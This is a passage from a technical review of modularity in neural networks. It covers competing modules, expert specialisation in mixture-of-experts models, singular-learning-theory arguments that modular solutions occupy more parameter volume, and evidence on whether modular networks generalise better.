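The finding about circuit size held up better. After automatic pruning, the circuits for CIFAR-10 classes had on average 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in a modular one, and those for MNIST had about 38% more. Some of this difference may arise simply because the reward shrinks most of the connections in a layer, which leaves fewer for a circuit to use. A network with equally many weak connections in random places would be a useful control.

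### When separate wiring gives separate functions

In Béna and Goodman's digit networks, the two groups of neurons specialised only when nearly all the possible connections between them were missing. Networks with fewer of these connections were less accurate, but they also had fewer parameters. Béna and Goodman then varied the rest of the design to see what else specialisation requires.

The inputs affected specialisation most. When each group received only its own digit, the number of connections between the groups largely determined how much they specialised. When both groups received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended more on each group having too few neurons to recognise both. Groups also specialised more when each received letters from a different set, since learning to recognise one set helps less with recognising a different set.

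The outputs also affected specialisation, though less obviously. When each group had its own output and the more confident output gave the answer, one group often came to determine most of the answers. That group had to recognise both digits, so it scored low on specialisation. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that determining the answer and supplying information to the group that does so are also different functions, which their measures miss.

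Specialisation can also change while a network processes a single input. Groups with many connections between them lost most of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images, where each moment brings new information, specialisation continued to fall. When the two digits appeared at different times, both groups processed the first until the second appeared. An ablation that covers the whole computation would average over these changes.

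Other researchers have directly trained parts of a network to perform separate functions, without restricting the connections between them. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) finds that a suitable loss alone produces functional modules in a fully connected network. But the network uses many of its connections for inhibition, to cancel activity that would not arise if the groups were unconnected. Removing the connections between groups improved performance further.

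A penalty on shared information has a weaker effect on the wiring. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* trained a recurrent network to separate two chaotic signals. With the penalty, the network's two groups of units came to favour different outputs, and an index of this difference was 0.17, compared with 0.02 without the penalty. The standard deviation was 0.15, so the groups differed very little in some runs.

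### Modules that compete for images

Rossigneux leaves the connections unconstrained and makes groups of neurons compete to process each image. The method, Sparse Competitive Modules, splits a layer into modules and computes each module's energy, the length of its activation vector. It then sets the activations of all but the highest-energy module to zero, so the classification loss trains only that module in the layer.

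A module with slightly stronger responses could win more images, receive more training and eventually win everything. To prevent this, Rossigneux converts the energies into probabilities, qₖ, which are proportional to exp(Eₖ/τ), where τ controls how strongly they favour the winner. The training loss is then

classification loss + α [average of H(q) over images − H(average of q)]

H is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when all modules have equal probability. The first entropy term favours concentrating the probability on one module for each image, and the second favours using all the modules across images.

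Suppose there are two modules and two images. If each image is clearly assigned to a different module, the bracket equals 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. If both images are clearly assigned to the same module, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If both modules are equally likely for each image, it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The loss is lowest in the first case. Neither entropy term uses the images' labels.

Rossigneux tested the method mainly on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs of 100 classes, with four modules in one layer of a small convolutional network. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network and 57.7% for one trained with the clusterability reward of Golechha and colleagues. The choice of module carried far more information about the class with competition (0.65) than in the ordinary network (0.04) or with the clusterability reward (0.05). This measure would be 0 if module and class were unrelated,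 and about 1.39 if each class always used the same one of four equally used modules.

Competition in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but competition in the second or third did not lower it in a single run of each. Early features are probably useful for many classes, so restricting an image to a quarter of them does more harm. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, whose arithmetic networks specialised least in their first layer.

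The ablation results are more mixed. Rossigneux assigned each class to the module it used most and removed one module at a time. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Layer | Module's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability reward | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
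| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability reward | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network were almost as selective as the competing modules. The CIFAR-10 ablations lacked this comparison, which shows that class-specific damage arises easily without any modular training. Competition has a clear advantage over ordinary training only in the third layer. The clusterability reward also produces large differences, but its modules divide the classes very unevenly. In the third layer, one module had 86 of the 100 classes, whereas each competing module had 23 to 28.

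### Specialised parts that can't work alone

To find out which part of the method matters, Rossigneux kept the two entropy terms but left all the modules on during training. Different classes still came to excite different modules, but accuracy fell sharply when only the most active module stayed on at test time, because the modules had learned to rely on each other. Modules trained one at a time could classify inputs on their own.

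However, the modules were not interchangeable with a whole layer. Switching on all the modules of a network trained with competition in two layers reduced its accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%. Each module had learned to work without the others' output, so the added output disrupted the later layers.

The same problem appears in language models built from experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters so that parts of it could run alone. A standard model scores its 128 experts separately for each word or word fragment and uses the top eight. EMO averages these scores over a whole document, uses the averages to select a limited pool of experts, and chooses the experts for every word in the document from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly during training, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

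When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on questions about that subject, compared with 10 for a standard model. With an eighth of the experts, EMO lost 3 points and the standard model lost 15. This large gain in independence came with a fairly small loss of accuracy in the complete EMO model, which scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard one on four of five sets of benchmarks and slightly above it on the fifth.

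### How much pressure modules need

Modular networks were often about as accurate as ordinary ones, so accuracy alone hardly favours either kind, as in the simulations of Clune and colleagues. Yet without pressure towards modularity, the choice of module is almost unrelated to the input's class, and layers barely divide into clusters.

The amount of pressure needed depends on what counts as a module. Changing the starting weights was enough to produce modular wiring in fully connected networks. The experiments with the clusterability reward are less informative about the minimum pressure needed, because Golechha and colleagues mostly set λ to 40. At that setting, raising C from 0.25 to 1 lowers the loss by 30, while going from guessing to perfect answers on ten classes lowers it by only 2.3.

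Rossigneux used a much weaker loss term. With α = 0.1 and four modules, perfect routing lowers the loss by about 0.14, while classifying 100 classes correctly can lower it by 4.6. This was enough to make different classes excite different modules, but to make the modules work independently, Rossigneux had to switch off the rest of the layer on every training image.

### Modules and human categories

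The competing modules partly follow recognisable categories. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although training never included these groups. Rossigneux also trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the class pairs that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% by chance. The figure would have been just under 50% if each of the four modules had split neatly in half, so the eight-module division only loosely refines the four-module one.

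Similar appearance could explain much of this, since dogs look alike as well as belonging to the same category. In the CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues, the cluster that mainly recognised ships also helped with airplanes and birds. They suggest this is because all three have a pointed front. It is at least as plausible that the cluster responds to blue backgrounds, which probably confused the masked networks of Csordás and colleagues. Under either explanation, the cluster doesn't correspond to an ordinary human category.

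In EMO, groups of experts specialise in subjects such as mathematics or computer code, while the experts in standard models respond more to features such as punctuation and prepositions. But the training method encourages this specialisation by making all the words in a document share a pool of experts. The pools can therefore differ only in ways that whole documents differ, most obviously in subject.

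Without such a constraint, experts match subjects poorly. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds little relation between which experts are active and which source a text comes from within the Pile, a large collection of training text. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that inputs use the same experts when the model represents them similarly, but that the resulting patterns are hard to interpret. In deeper layers, even texts with unrelated meanings activate nearly the same experts.

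*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. It describes experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as handling "and" and "or", though some in the middle and later layers come close to covering a subject. These findings are compatible if most experts have functions that can be described but are much narrower than a subject. An analyst who looks for a chemistry module might then find dozens of small ones, most of which also process other texts.

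## Why weakly coupled solutions might be simpler

Suppose a network has to compute two unrelated functions, each of which turns its own 10 bits of input into one bit of output. A table with a row for every possible input needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows for each function, so two tables need 2,048 rows in total. A single table that treated both outputs as depending on all 20 bits would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows.

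A function is therefore much simpler to describe if it splits into independent parts, but the weights of a network that computes it may not split. The large table and the two small ones describe the same function, and a network can compute it with every neuron involved in both halves, as the fully mixed copying network does. So a preference for simple functions does not make training favor separate paths over mixed ones.

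To compare solutions, we need a measure of simplicity that applies to weights. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses volume, the share of all parameter settings that compute a function to within some tolerance. The function's description length is −log₂ of that share. If one setting in 1,024 computes the function, its description length is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This can differ from the length of a table or computer program that specifies the same function. Bushnaq suspects that for some kinds of network, functions with short programs also have short descriptions in the weights, but has not proved it and doubts that it is true of all kinds.

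Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already applied volume to modules. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training tends to end at solutions surrounded by many other settings with almost the same loss.
2. Free directions, which are ways to change the parameters without changing what the network computes on the data, enlarge this surrounding region. They enlarge it most when the network can move along all of them at once.
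3. Free directions in separate modules never get in each other's way.
4. Links between modules can make them do so.

If all four are true, then among solutions that are otherwise alike, training should favour the more modular ones.

### The volume around a solution

Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings near a solution whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the solution's local learning coefficient:

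λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε × d log V(ε)/dε

The idea comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduces the measure for neural networks and a way to estimate it in large ones.

If a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes this interval 10 times shorter, so λ = ½. A weight that never affects the loss adds nothing to λ. In simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ the effective parameter count. The table compares three losses whose weights range from −1 to 1.

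| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Share with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Share with loss below 10⁻⁶ | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A point | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 2 |
| w₁², with w₂ and w₃ free | A plane | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | A cross | 5.6% | 0.8% | 1 |

On the plane, w₂ and w₃ can change in any combination without raising the loss, so their free directions do not interact. At the centre of the cross, where w₁ and w₂ are both zero, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but once w₁ has moved, w₂ can't. This interaction makes the effective parameter count 1 instead of the 0 we would get if both weights were free together. Curvature does not measure this interaction, because the loss at the centre is flat to second order in every direction.

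Bushnaq and colleagues adapt the standard definition in two ways. They measure loss as the average squared difference from the trained network's own outputs, since two networks can make equally large errors while computing different functions. They also keep the loss cutoff ε above zero, so that tiny differences in output are treated as noise. The parameter count therefore depends on ε. If the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The parameter w counts as one parameter when ε is well below 0.0002, but as half a parameter when ε is well above it. How to choose ε is an open problem.

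### Why a learner might prefer volume

For a Bayesian learner, the preference follows from how it updates probabilities. The learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates these probabilities with each example. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL), so settings more than about 1/n above the lowest loss have lost most of their weight. The total weight of a solution and its neighbours is roughly V(1/n), or n^(−λ).

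If two solutions have equal loss but one has two fewer effective parameters, its λ is lower by 1. After 1,000 examples, it is about 1,000 times as probable as the other, if the two are otherwise alike. *Patterning* (2026) likewise states that this coefficient decides which of several equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning favours. However, the solution with the lower λ would lose this advantage if its loss were only 0.007 higher per example.

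The coefficient also measures description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that n examples can be transmitted by sending a suitable model and then the data encoded with it, with an extra length of about λ log n. Each effective parameter therefore adds ½ log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits for 1,000 examples. Free parameters add no bits, because they can take any value.

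Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Versions of a model with higher estimated coefficients generally needed more distinct values, and the relationship was roughly linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track compressibility, but the experiment did not measure modularity.

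### Free directions in separate modules add up

Ordinary networks have many free directions. One comes from scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. If two neurons always have the same activation on the data, only the sum of their weights to each neuron in the next layer matters, so a next layer of 100 neurons gives 100 free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues also find free directions when several ReLU neurons always switch on and off together.

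In the copying network with separate paths, each path has two weights, and only their product affects the output. For example, doubling the weight into h₁ and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. With the missing cross-connections held at zero, the network has four weights and two free directions, so its effective parameter count is 2.

The same addition works for any two separate modules. Their total loss is L₁ + L₂, where each part depends only on one module's weights. If both parts are below ε/2, the total is below ε, and if the total is below ε, so are both parts. The volumes therefore satisfy

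V₁(ε/2) × V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) × V₂(ε)

Halving ε changes each volume by only a constant factor, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(λ₁ + λ₂). The coefficients and the free directions both add across modules. If two modules have 100 weights each, with 30 free directions in one and 40 in the other, the network has 70 free directions and an effective parameter count of 130.

In the network with weak cross-connections, the second output also uses h₁, since y₂ = h₂ − 0.1h₁. Doubling the weight into h₁ therefore changes the second output, even if the first path halves its outgoing weight to compensate. The second path can correct this by doubling the weight out of h₂ and halving the weight into it, but then the two paths have to change together. This reduces the two free directions to one and raises the effective parameter count from 2 to 3.

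For larger networks, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty for every variable vᵢ that module 1 passes to module 2:

L₁ + Σᵢ average of (vᵢ − vᵢ*)²

Here vᵢ* is the variable's value in the trained network. Changes to module 1 that keep this loss at zero don't alter module 2's inputs, so they cannot interact with changes inside module 2. Each linking variable adds a condition, which usually rules out some previously free directions.

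### How much a weak link costs

Suppose a linking variable reaches the other module through a weight w. Changing the variable by d then adds about w²d² to the loss, so d can be as large as √ε/w. At ε = 0.0001, the variable can move by 0.01 if w is 1 and by 0.1 if w is 0.1. If w is 0.01, it can move by 1, which is hardly a restriction if its normal range is about that size. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a link of weight w removes this share of the free directions that a link of weight 1 removes:

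1 − 2 log w / log ε

For w = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the share is 1 − 2 × (−1)/(−4) = ½, using logarithms to base 10, so two such links count as one link of weight 1. The volumes agree. A link of weight 1 leaves about a hundredth of the variable's range available, and two links of weight 0.1 leave about a tenth each, which multiply to a hundredth. A link with weight at or below √ε (here 0.01) counts as no link.

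The formula treats the links as independent and equally restrictive, and Bushnaq and colleagues offer it only as a rough approximation. It also measures lost volume, whereas they define the effective parameter count as the rate at which volume shrinks. By that definition, a single link of fixed weight w would count fully when ε is below w² and not at all when ε is above it. Lost volume seems the better measure because it determines how much probability a Bayesian learner gives a solution. Both measures depend on the cutoff ε. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the formula counts a link of weight 0.1 as three quarters of a full link.

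The formula leads to a rule for finding modules by minimising the sum of log(w/√ε) over the links between them, whereas the n-cut adds up the weights themselves. Cutting three links of weight 0.1 removes a total weight of 0.3, less than cutting one link of weight 1. Under the logarithmic rule with ε = 0.0001, the three weak links add 3 to the sum and the strong one adds 2. The rule therefore gives lower sums to divisions whose modules interact through a few variables, even if those variables have large effects.

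### The interaction basis

To apply such a rule, researchers must first choose the variables. Neurons are a poor choice because free directions can mix them without changing the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues propose new coordinates for each layer, called the interaction basis. They drop directions in which the activations never vary and rescale the rest to vary equally. They then rotate the axes to line up with the directions that most affect the output, and drop directions that have no effect. In a linear network, this separates the computation into independent chains.

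In a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that instead aligns the axes with their effect on the next layer. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions where activations vary most, regardless of their effects. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they counted how many interactions between directions the network needs to keep its performance.

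The results were best on five small CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the new basis always needed fewer interactions than PCA. About 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, one direction carried nearly all the information about whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle. Using the true labels to correct this direction raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that the network uses it to distinguish animals from vehicles.

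In five transformers that add numbers modulo 113, the new basis always needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer, but did so across the feed-forward layer in only three. These models combine waves of several frequencies, so the frequencies are natural candidates for modules. The researchers picked the simplest of the five models and tuned a setting, and the search for modules then mostly separated its frequencies. The search worked less well on the other models, and the researchers conclude that it isn't reliable. The first paper's summary, that the method gives modular representations of toy models, therefore overstates the results.

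The directions were no easier to interpret than those from PCA in either GPT-2 small or a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and the researchers found no evidence of modules. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. They suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions, which rules out superposition. Their search also only approximated the proposed rule, because it maximised Newman's Q on the logarithms of the interaction strengths. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence against this way of finding modules than against the claim that modular solutions have more volume.

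### The cross-connections don't stay fixed

Training can change every weight, but the calculation for separate modules holds the weights between them fixed. Whether those weights are fixed can determine the result, as it does for the copying networks. The table gives the effective parameter count when the four cross-connections are fixed and when all eight weights can change.

| Network | Cross-connections fixed | All weights free to change |
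|---|---|---|
| Separate paths | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Weak cross-connections | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Fully mixed | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

The advantage of separate paths disappears once all the weights can change. The outputs are correct whenever the second layer undoes the first, and for almost any choice of the first layer's four weights, exactly one set of second-layer weights does so. Every solution therefore has four free directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the outputs. We could gradually turn the separate network into the weakly connected one while keeping the outputs the same throughout. These networks are linear, so the two kinds of solution may not have equally many free directions in realistic networks. The example still shows that fewer links between modules need not mean fewer effective parameters.

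Keeping modules apart may also require constraints that the calculation leaves out. If two modules each have 50 neurons in both of two neighbouring layers, 5,000 possible weights run between them. Most of these weights have to stay near zero, and each one that does adds a constraint. A mixed network may have to hold the same weights at other values, so either network could have more constraints. Bushnaq met a similar difficulty when trying to prove that transformers can represent simple programs with few constraints, because it is hard to stop unused parameters from interfering with the computation.

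Bushnaq and colleagues write that they cannot confidently conclude that better-separated networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They present the argument as a heuristic that applies only if all else is equal. They add that modularity might raise the count for some other reason, or that real tasks might have no accurate modular solutions.

### How many solutions of each kind exist

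Where a Bayesian learner ends up depends on how many solutions of each kind there are, as well as the volume around each one. Suppose a modular solution has 1,000 times as much volume around it as a non-modular one, but there are a million non-modular solutions for every modular one. The learner would end up with a non-modular solution about 99.9% of the time. More data increases the advantage of a lower coefficient without changing the number of solutions, so with enough data the learner would favor solutions with the lower coefficient. Nobody knows how much data that would take in a real network.

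Bushnaq and colleagues raise the possibility that non-modular networks have fewer effective parameters, but say they know of no compelling reason why they should. Reuse could be one, since a shared adder may need fewer parameters than two separate ones. Simplicity would then favour sharing, at least if moving the numbers to the shared adder takes few parameters. Yet the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned the same addition twice, so either moving the numbers takes many parameters or training does not follow the effective parameter count closely.

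### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The preference for volume is a result about Bayesian learning, which weighs every parameter setting at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start. It can't jump between distant solutions, and it may stop before exploring even the region around it. In the dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Bushnaq says gradient descent "maybe, sorta, kind of" approximates an ideal Bayesian learner. Bushnaq later proved an error bound, but only for Bayesian learning.

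*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a way to connect the two by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as its own Bayesian model. It cites several studies in which this approach gave useful information about networks trained in the ordinary way. These studies support using the coefficient to describe a solution that gradient descent has found, but they do not show that gradient descent reached that solution because its coefficient was low.

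Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) state in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* that gradient descent tends to find solutions with many free directions. But if a network has far more parameters than its task requires, almost any solution will have many free directions, so finding them in trained networks is not evidence that gradient descent is biased toward such solutions.

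The networks that Filan and colleagues started from modular weights also tell against a strong preference. They stayed more modular than ordinary ones, whereas a learner that chose solutions by volume alone would end up in the same place from either start. So either the more modular solutions do not have much more volume, or gradient descent does not choose by volume. (Rescaling alone can change the n-cut, so these networks may differ less in function than their scores suggest.)

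### Tests that come close

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure both learning coefficients and modularity in networks that fit the same data equally well. Li's *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks* proposes using learning coefficients to detect modules in transformers and follow them through training, but no results seem to have appeared.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates a refined local learning coefficient for each attention head in two-layer transformers. The coefficients start out similar and diverge during training, in patterns characteristic of each type of head. The coefficient can therefore detect specialisation, but it does not measure how strongly a head depends on other heads.

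The closest test is in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They studied how the language model Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward layers), learns to match brackets, and used ablation to find the circuit responsible. They also changed the parameters of two components together and compared the effect on the model's predictions with the sum of the effects of changing each separately. For fully separate modules, the difference would be zero. For the loss w₁²w₂², starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0, changing either parameter alone has no effect, so the difference is the entire joint effect.

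These differences tracked how strongly pairs of components interacted when Ji and colleagues ablated them together. This supports one step of the argument, that parts which depend on each other in the computation also interact in the loss. When the loss became more sensitive to a component's parameters, the component's causal effect also tended to grow (a median correlation of 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Ji and colleagues did not divide the model into modules or compare models that differ in modularity.

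Part of the difficulty is that the local learning coefficient is hard to measure. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists the few kinds of network for which the exact coefficient is known, and derives only an upper bound for another. In large models, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones. Ji and colleagues found that, with the sampler's standard settings, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Samples that stayed close enough to preserve the predictions provided almost no information beyond the assumptions built into the method. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a faster way to estimate local volume, which needs few samples and also works for networks that are not at a minimum of the loss.

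Researchers could test this argument directly on the networks of Filan and colleagues. They could train one group from ordinary starting weights and another from modular ones, match the groups for loss, and compare the volumes around the solutions with all the weights free to change. If the volumes around the modular solutions were no larger, the argument would fail for these networks. If they were much larger, researchers would next have to find out why gradient descent seldom reaches such solutions from ordinary starting weights.

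## Whether modular networks generalise better

Even if training does not favour modular networks, they would be worth seeking if they performed better on data outside their training set. The claim that they do may mean that an architecture built from modules does better on a task with matching parts, or that the more modular networks do better among ordinary ones. It may also mean that modularity causes the improvement and doesn't just accompany it. Most of the evidence concerns architectures with built-in modules, so it is a poor guide to networks that become slightly modular during ordinary training.

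### Why smaller inputs could mean less data

Salatiello gives a reason to expect modular networks to generalise better. If a module receives only the information it needs, changes in other information can't affect its output. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to predict how much training data a network needs.

They treat a network as linear in its parameters, so each parameter multiplies a fixed feature of the input and the output is the sum. The function to be learned is a similar sum over infinitely many features, but the network controls only the first p of them. The features matter less and less along the list, and the part of the function that the network can't reach has size

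c(p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m)

Here m is the number of dimensions in which the input varies, c is the size of the whole function, and Ω sets how quickly the problem gets harder as dimensions are added. The best fit to the experiments is c = 1.15 and Ω = 1.57. With these values, a network with 1,000 parameters misses about 6% of the function when the input has two dimensions and 89% when it has nine. More parameters help only if there are enough examples to set them, so the data needed grows roughly exponentially with m.

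If the function is a sum of modules that each take only b numbers computed from the input, and the network has the same form, Boopathy and colleagues replace m with b in the exponent. When each module takes two numbers, the network with 1,000 parameters misses 6% even if the full input has nine dimensions. They conclude that the amount of data needed does not depend on m.

That claim is slightly too strong. The proof assumes more than m × b parameters, and the dependence on m vanishes only when there are more training values than parameters. The data must therefore grow at least in proportion to m, which is still far better than exponential growth. A more serious limitation is that the linear model gives every module the same features, so only the sum of the modules' parameters matters. The theory therefore doesn't address how to determine which module should do what.

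### Finding what each module should read

In the first experiment, Boopathy and colleagues trained networks on sums of sine waves, where each wave depends only on the input's position along one random direction. Each module in the modular networks also received only the input's position along one direction, but had to learn which one. Learning the directions turned out to be the hard part. When the modules started from random directions, the modular networks did worse than ordinary ones, even though their architecture matched the task.

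Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a procedure that chooses the starting directions before ordinary training. It estimates how large the weights would have to be to fit the training data along each candidate direction, then adjusts the direction to make the required weights smaller. Suppose the answer depends only on x₁, and the inputs (0, 1) and (2, 1.01) have the answers 0 and 1. The answer has to rise by 1 over a distance of 2 along x₁, but over a distance of only 0.01 along x₂, which takes a slope 200 times as steep and therefore much larger weights.

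With this procedure, the modular networks needed the least data. The amount they needed still rose with the number of dimensions, contrary to the theory, and Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising modular networks. They also counted a squared error of 1.5 as success, although in their fitted theory a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 1.15. The comparison may therefore show how much data each network needs to avoid overfitting badly, not how much it needs to learn the function. A variant with five dimensions and 1,000 examples gives clearer evidence, with errors of 1.30 for ordinary networks, 0.56 for modular ones and 0.39 for modular ones with the procedure.

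In the second experiment, Compositional CIFAR-10, each input combined several photographs, and the networks had to classify each one. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly when each input contained six. Random guessing would get 10% right.

| Test | Ordinary | Modular | Modular with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of classes | 42.9 | 45.7 | 50.5 |
| Only combinations absent from training | 42.6 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
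| Any combination, after training on very noisy images | 31.8 | 34.7 | 34.7 |

Six photographs allow a million combinations of classes, and a million random training examples would cover about 63% of them. Yet testing only on new combinations lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, even for the ordinary networks. The modular networks therefore recognised photographs more accurately but handled new combinations no better.

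Some of their advantage may also come from reuse. The modules shared weights, so anything one module learned about recognising a photograph helped with the other positions. An ordinary network has to learn this separately for each position, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice. Testing a modular network with different weights in each module would show how much separation contributes without reuse.

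### Modules that do not specialise

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested any benefit of good modules separately from the ability of networks to learn them. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks in which a rule number determines the calculation. In the simplest tasks, the answer is αx₁ + βx₂, and each rule has its own α and β. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had one module per rule.

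Mittal and colleagues compared modular networks with single networks that had no modules. In some of the modular networks, they assigned each rule to a module. The others had to learn the assignment during training, either from the rule number alone or from the whole input.

The networks with assigned modules usually did best, both on familiar data and on data with a wider range of inputs or longer sequences. Their advantage was greatest when there were many rules. When the networks had to learn the assignment from the whole input, modular networks did only slightly better than single ones. With few rules, single networks often did as well or better.

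The learned modules did poorly because training left some of them nearly idle while others handled several rules. One measure of this collapse is 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module), where R is the number of modules. With four modules, the score is 0 if all are used equally and 0.8 if the least-used one does 5% of the work. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, which is also when specialisation would have helped most. Choosing the module based on the rule number alone reduced the problem but did not remove it.

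Collapse also occurs on data not generated by artificial rules. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) report in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* that the original training method for mixtures of experts can divide even MNIST digits very poorly among the experts.

Mittal and colleagues show that a modular architecture can allow a better solution than the one training finds. They used fresh data at every training step, so they did not test whether modules reduce the amount of data needed.

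### Which combinations must appear in training

A network that learned the right modules should be able to use them in new combinations. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when this is guaranteed for hypernetworks, which are networks that generate the weights of another network. In their setting, each module is a table of weights, and each task uses a weighted sum of a few tables:

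W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

A "teacher" hypernetwork produces the training examples. A "student" hypernetwork of the same form has to learn the tables (Θ) and infer the amounts (z) for each task, without access to either.

Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student may still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. Because the order of the neurons in a layer doesn't matter, the student can learn modules 1 to 3 with the neurons in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Each group works by itself, but adding modules 1 and 6 mixes up weights that belong to different neurons. Training tasks that combine 3 with 4 prevent this by forcing the student to use the same neuron order for all six modules.

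Schug and colleagues prove that if the training tasks include all the modules and link them in this way, a student that fits those tasks perfectly will solve every new combination of modules. The student must also be no larger than the teacher, because a larger student could memorise each task in a separate module. The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

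The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Hypernetworks solved module combinations that were missing from training, while two common designs without modules did not. But when one module was missing from the training tasks altogether, the hypernetworks did worse than the other two designs. They also did worse when a new task combined more modules than any training task had. A student slightly larger than the teacher was easier to train, but a much larger one often generalised less well.

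Each module that the student learns can be a mixture of several of the teacher's modules, as long as a linear map can recover the teacher's modules from the student's. A network can therefore generalise to new combinations without having parts that an analyst could study one at a time.

Generalising to new combinations does not require a modular architecture either. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary fully connected networks on similar tasks, each combining up to three of 16 modules. The networks also received information about the task, such as a written description or some worked examples. On new combinations, they predicted between 95% and 100% of the variation in the answers. Training on more tasks improved generalisation, and so did using larger networks, even though larger networks have more room to memorise.

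Redhardt and colleagues also prove that an ordinary network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They don't prove that gradient descent will find this solution. Ordinary networks also did worse when the training tasks left groups of modules unconnected.

These results make it hard to claim that networks need built-in modules to recombine what they have learned, though such modules may still reduce the data or network size required. The 2026 paper *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* addresses the same question for language models and gives conditions under which training could recover reusable reasoning skills from worked solutions.

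### Comparing ordinary networks

If modularity matters in ordinary networks, more modular networks should do better on new data. Redhardt and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They used a linear readout to predict which modules a task used from the activations in a network's middle layers. The more accurate the readout was, the better the network generalised. In networks that generalised poorly, this information was hard to recover from the deeper layers even when the input explicitly listed the modules.

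However, a linear readout does not measure coupling. Saha and colleagues found a direction that carried information about motion but that their networks did not need. The correlation may also arise because success makes the modules readable. Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a model solves nearly all the tasks, it must be possible to recover the modules from the information it receives about the task, though not necessarily with a linear readout.

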